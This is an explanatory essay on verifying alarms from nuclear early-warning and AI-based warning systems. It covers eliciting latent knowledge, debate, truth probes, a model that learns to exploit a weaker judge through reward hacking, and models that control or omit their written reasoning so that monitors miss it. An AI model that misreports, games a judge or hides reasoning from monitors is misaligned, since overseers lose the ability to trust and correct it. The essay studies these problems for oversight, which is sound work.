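| Log of past alarms | If the fault has happened before | If the input has occurred before | Weak, as an enemy can copy an old fault |
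| Self-tests and message checks | Usually | No | Only crude tampering |
| Raw sensor data against the display | Yes, if the fault is after the sensor | Only if it enters after the sensor | Only if it enters after the sensor |
| Comparison of command posts | Unless they share the component | Only if their software differs | Only if the enemy has not reached them all |
| Infrared against radar, with a set time | Usually | Usually, but not the purpose of a launch | Harder to defeat, but not impossible |
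| Detection of unfamiliar inputs | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Several models | If the fault affects only one | Only if their training data differ enough | Weak if they share data |

The three best-known alarms each needed a different part of the table:

- In 1979, self-tests had little to find because simulated data had entered the live computers, but the raw sensor data showed no missiles.
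- In 1980, the raw data and the conflicting displays exposed a failed component, which checks on outgoing messages might have caught first.
- In 1983, the satellite's own checks passed because it had detected real sunlight, so the best test was ground radar, once missiles would have been above its horizon.

### When the checks themselves mislead

An implausible pattern, such as the five missiles that Petrov's system reported, may be caused by a fault, but it may also be an attack that nobody planned for. The officer needs to ask whether a known fault produces this pattern, not just whether it looks odd.

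An enemy could also imitate a known fault. If officers had learned to ignore displays full of 2s, an enemy with access to the network could send some before a real attack. An officer who sees an odd pattern should therefore check the direct sensor data before dismissing the alarm. If the sensors show missiles, the 2s are no longer a reason to doubt it.

Adding checks also adds ways to fail, as NORAD's line-test messages did in June 1980. Borning describes a similar problem with the first space shuttle, which had four main computers running the same software and a fifth running a different system. A correction to an earlier timing error left a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would be out of step when the crew turned the system on. This mismatch occurred at the last minute and delayed the launch, and it could not have happened with a single computer.

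Other checks take too long to help the officers on duty during an alarm. Specialists spent months on the faulty chip from June 1980. They inspected more than 400 circuits with over 3,000 wires, corrected wiring errors, and had several laboratories study the tarnish on the chip's pins, which turned out not to be the cause. This work made later false alarms less likely.

The northern radars could detect an intercontinental missile within about 15 minutes, halfway through its flight, which left time to check the warning and use the result. A missile from a nearby submarine might land before even a 10-minute check was finished. An agency should time every check in exercises and remove from the alarm checklist any that take too long to affect the decision. An officer who has time only for the quick checks should tell her superior which others she has not made.

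## Checking a system that sees what its users cannot

Checks on sensors, messages and computers can show that a warning system is in working order, but they help less in judging a warning based on a pattern that nobody can recognise. Officers who accept only the warnings they can verify will learn little from the system that they could not have found out without it, but accepting every warning would leave them with no protection from its mistakes.

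Suppose a system warns of 20 real threats over ten years, and officers can confirm 12 of them from other evidence. If the officers insist on confirmation, they will dismiss the other eight, the ones the state most needed the system to find. If they never ask for it, they will believe all 20 along with every false warning.

Confirming something is often much easier than finding it, which makes this dilemma less severe. CIA analysts did not connect the photographs of the *Aleksandrovsk* until January 1963, but they could probably have checked the match quickly if a computer had put them side by side. The dilemma remains for warnings that people can't confirm even when they know where to look. These are mostly about an enemy's intentions, since radar can usually confirm within minutes whether missiles are in flight.

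Self-tests and message checks can't show whether a report matches what the system's own calculations imply about the enemy. On NORAD's old computers, engineers could read the rules that turned sensor data into a display. In a machine-learning model, training determines how sensor data becomes a report by adjusting a huge number of values until the model's answers score well. If people do the scoring, training rewards answers they believe, whether or not those answers are true.

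### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault. An AI system operates the vault's machinery to protect a diamond. It predicts what the security camera would show after each of many possible plans, then carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. But the footage would look just as good if someone had swapped the diamond for a fake or tampered with the camera.

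To predict such footage correctly, the model must somehow account for the tampering in its calculations, even though nothing on the screen reveals it. In this sense the model "knows" about the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the model to report such facts. Its developers could add a component, which Christiano and colleagues call a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They would train the reporter on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer.

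Training could produce either of two reporters. A "direct translator" reports what the model has inferred in human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after seeing the footage and answers with that. Both answer every training question correctly, so the developers can't tell from the scores which one they have. If the people who label the training cases make a mistake, the human simulator scores higher because it copies the mistake.

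The same two reporters would behave as follows in a warning system trained on analysts' judgements:

| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Attack preparations that analysts would recognise | Attack | Attack |
| A week that analysts would correctly call quiet | No attack | No attack |
| Preparations that only the model detects | Attack | No attack |
| A decoy that only the model sees through | No attack | Attack |

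A human simulator, which imitates the analysts' judgement, would pass every test that analysts could mark but fail in exactly the cases for which the state needed the system. But if the system reports an attack that no analyst would have suspected, it is probably not just imitating the analysts, though the alarm could still be wrong for another reason.

More sensors would help, and Christiano and colleagues recommend having many independent ones. But they don't want to rely on extra sensors, because a sufficiently capable system might defeat every one. That worry is greater for the vault's AI, which chooses plans, than for a warning system that only reports. The more likely danger for the latter is an enemy who falsifies the sensor data.

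Better training data would help too. A trusted person could tamper with the vault in ways that fool other people, then label those cases correctly. A warning agency could likewise stage decoys and hidden preparations in exercises. Christiano and colleagues object that this training might produce a reporter that imitates the best-informed person instead of an average one, and that such a reporter would still miss tricks no human understands. They want a method that works in the worst case, but an agency would still benefit greatly from a system that missed only those tricks.

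*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that training cannot fully remove this uncertainty if it relies only on feedback about a system's behaviour. Such training cannot guarantee honesty, even if all the feedback is correct. In the paper's example, an AI weather reporter's wind gauge jams and always shows no wind. If its developers check its answers against another station, they can reward it for ignoring the jammed gauge. They can't do the same for questions about sunshine if they have no measurement of sunshine.

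The theorem means that a perfect test record can't guarantee that a system is honest. It does not show that dishonest systems are likely, nor does it rule out methods that examine a model's internal workings. Lange would not defer to a system outside the area in which people have validated it, and they can validate it only on cases whose answers they can find out.

### Letting two systems argue

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a remedy in 2018. One AI system argues that an attack is coming, another argues that it is not, and each can respond to the other's claims. A judge who knows less than either system decides which is right. Developers can also train the systems by rewarding the winner. Irving and colleagues hoped that a false claim would be harder to defend than to expose, so the judge would need to check only the points on which the debaters disagree.

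Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report five experiments with a total of 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In one experiment, debate helped a little. Non-experts were asked to choose between a true and a false statement about subjects such as supersonic aircraft, and about half began with a mistaken general belief about the subject. The participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns each of up to 100 words.

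Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after debate. Among people who questioned a single AI adviser that argued for an assigned answer, it fell from 51% to 49%. The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the final score is not impressive. A score of 58% is consistent with 53 correct answers from 92 people, and coin tosses would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The groups were also so small that the gap between 58% and 49% could be due to chance.

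Two other results from Carro and colleagues are more useful to a warning centre. Judgements made with at least 85% confidence after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the total. When individual judgements were combined by a vote weighted by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 46% before debate to 65% after it. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy further. An agency might therefore do better to have several officers read the arguments and vote separately than to have them confer.

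Replacing the officers with a weaker AI judge is riskier. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a possible explanation for such mixed results. It tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. The stronger model in each pair proposed an answer and also acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree with that answer. The weaker model judged.

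The critic helped in three of the five pairs, cutting the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairs the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked its claims. In the other two pairs the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge did much less checking after a critique. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but an agency could check that both conditions hold before relying on a critic. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit.

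Debate may do more good during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker model, the judge, approved its answers. Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge's errors, so its approval rate rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with a critic, 72.6% without one, and 77.3% when the researchers trained the model on the true answers.

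This result depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long arguments. An officer under pressure could favour them too. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested having two AI advisers work through their differences together. The weakest judges did 6.3% better on average than with debate, while stronger judges did slightly worse.

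Christiano and colleagues doubt that debate could solve their problem in the worst case, even if it worked as intended. Training a model to find a pattern may take far less computing than training assistants that can explain the pattern to people. The two debaters may also miss the same things, especially if they are copies of one model.

### Training on cases that people can check

Another remedy is to train a system on easy cases and hope that its honesty carries over to hard ones. One version uses a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal signals. Engineers record the signals produced by simple statements they know to be true or false, and train the probe to tell the two groups apart. They then use it on statements nobody can check. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites evidence that such signals can predict whether a statement is true even when the model's text is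 misleading.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested probes and related methods under less convenient conditions, and none was reliable. A strategic warning system would face all three of their challenges:

- **A more noticeable feature than truth.** Most methods picked out a political statement's leaning when they should have picked out whether it was true. In a warning system, a probe might detect whether a report resembles what analysts fear.
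- **Rare threats.** In one test, 99% or all of the training examples were harmless. Every week in an archive used to train a detector of nuclear attacks would be harmless too.
- **Questions without a definite answer.** A good method should show low confidence when the model can't know the answer. An enemy leader may not yet have decided whether to attack.

Combining several methods helped only partly. The experiments used fairly small models from 2024, and probes might work better on newer ones. But an agency would need evidence of that from conditions like its own, because good results on balanced sets of clear questions are weak evidence of how well probes would work on rare attacks.

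### A warning from an unfamiliar pattern

Suppose a system monitors 4,000 streams of data about a rival state, such as its power use and rail traffic, and warns of an attack within a week. It cites 200 records, but each looks ordinary and no analyst can see what connects them.

Without the warning, the analysts would have put the chance of an attack that week at one in 1,000. If the system is sound, it would give such a warning before half of all attacks and in one of every 500 weeks without an attack. The warning would then have a likelihood ratio of 250 and raise the chance of an attack to 20%.

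But the analysts think there is a 20% chance that the system has learned to respond to something irrelevant, such as seasonal maintenance. In that case, it would give a warning in 2% of weeks whether or not an attack was coming. Allowing for this possibility lowers the likelihood ratio to about 72 and the chance of an attack to 7%. The warning also raises the chance that the system is unsound from 20% to 67%, because an unsound system would give ten times as many warnings in ordinary weeks as a sound one.

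The analysts can start by checking whether the records are real. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) shows how a person can test a claim by checking randomly chosen parts of it, even if she could not have produced the claim herself. If 40 of the 200 records were false, ten random checks would have about a 90% chance of finding at least one. If only one were false, the chance would be 5%.

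People also make mistakes when they check. If an analyst gets each check right 98% of the time, she has an 18% chance of making at least one mistake in ten checks. Zhang and colleagues' strict rule rejects a claim after one failed check, so a single mistake could lead her to reject an accurate set of records. In a warning centre, someone should look at the record again after a failed check before dismissing the warning.

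Even if the records are accurate, they don't show that the pattern means an attack. To test whether it does, the analysts could run the system on data from 300 quiet weeks that engineers had kept out of its training. On average, an unsound system would give about six warnings and a sound one fewer than one. If the system gave none, the chance of an attack would return to almost 20%.

The analysts could then ask what else should happen if the warning is right. Suppose the system predicts that missile launchers will leave a certain base by Thursday, which would happen before 80% of attacks but in only 5% of other weeks. If the launchers leave, the chance of an attack rises from 20% to 80%. If they stay, it falls to 5%. The analysts should use their own records to estimate how often the launchers leave in other weeks, because a prediction that usually comes true anyway would be weak evidence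 of an attack.

The analysts can do all this without understanding the pattern, which partly resolves the dilemma, but it takes days. If the system predicted an attack within the hour, they might have only the 7% to rely on. That would justify watching the enemy more closely, but not striking.

### What written reasoning reveals

The system could also write out its reasoning. This explanation may not match how it reached its answer, so the analysts should treat it mainly as a list of claims to check.

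Developers instead have a second AI model, called a monitor, search the written reasoning for signs that the first model is misbehaving. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that this has become harder. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, tends to write shorter reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and often leaves out the evidence that a monitor needs. In one test on health questions, researchers added information that shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. In Tao's experiment, GPT-3.5 similarly left out the AI warning that had changed its decision.

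OpenAI also tested how well models could control their written reasoning, for instance by avoiding certain words. In reasoning of about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 1.7%. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right answer. A model with this much control could leave something its users need to know out of its reasoning.

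The same tests offer some reassurance. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed to complete a task. Astra would probably need such reasoning to weigh 200 records, though it might not need it to react to a familiar pattern. Most of the worrying results came from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. OpenAI was testing its own product, but it had little reason to exaggerate a weakness, so its evidence of the decline is fairly credible.

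Monitors that could also see the model's actions caught far more sabotage than those that saw only its reasoning. Access to actions would help less with a warning system, because its most important action is its report.

The decline matters because people may take a lack of suspicious reasoning as a sign of honesty. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is misreporting, and that a monitor never raises a false alarm. If the monitor catches 80% of misreporting, the absence of an alarm lowers the chance to about 2%. If it catches only 40%, the chance falls only to about 6%. A written admission that the evidence points the other way would still be a strong reason to doubt the report.

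Future models may reveal even less. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses "looped Transformers", a design that can repeat calculations internally without writing out the steps. Several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the design further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning. The commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* predicts that written reasoning will very probably stop serving its present purpose within a year. That is a guess, but an agency that buys a system to use for decades should not depend on being able to read its reasoning. OpenAI itself calls for ways to audit models without relying on their written reasoning.

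### What officers could use during an alarm

Most of these remedies need months of preparation, and only some leave officers with anything to do once an alarm sounds.

| Remedy | Before deployment | During an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Training with debate or on checkable cases | Train the system and test it on new cases | Nothing |
| Probe of internal signals | Train the probe and test it on rare threats | Read the result in seconds |
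| Monitor of written reasoning | Measure how much misreporting it catches | Read any warning in seconds |
| One critique by a second model | Test the critic and the officers who will judge it | Read it in about a minute, then check its main claim |
| Full debate | Test it with officers as judges | Read about 600 words in two or three minutes, then check the disputed points |
| Random checks of records | Give officers direct access to the records | Make a few checks |
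| A prediction that people can check | Record how often similar predictions come true | Wait minutes for radar, or days for signs of an enemy's plans |

An officer with a minute to spare should probably use it to read a single critique of the warning from a second system, if the critique directs her to something she can check at once, such as a radar that shows nothing. If the agency has never compared the second system's accuracy with hers, she will have to judge the reliability of both systems.
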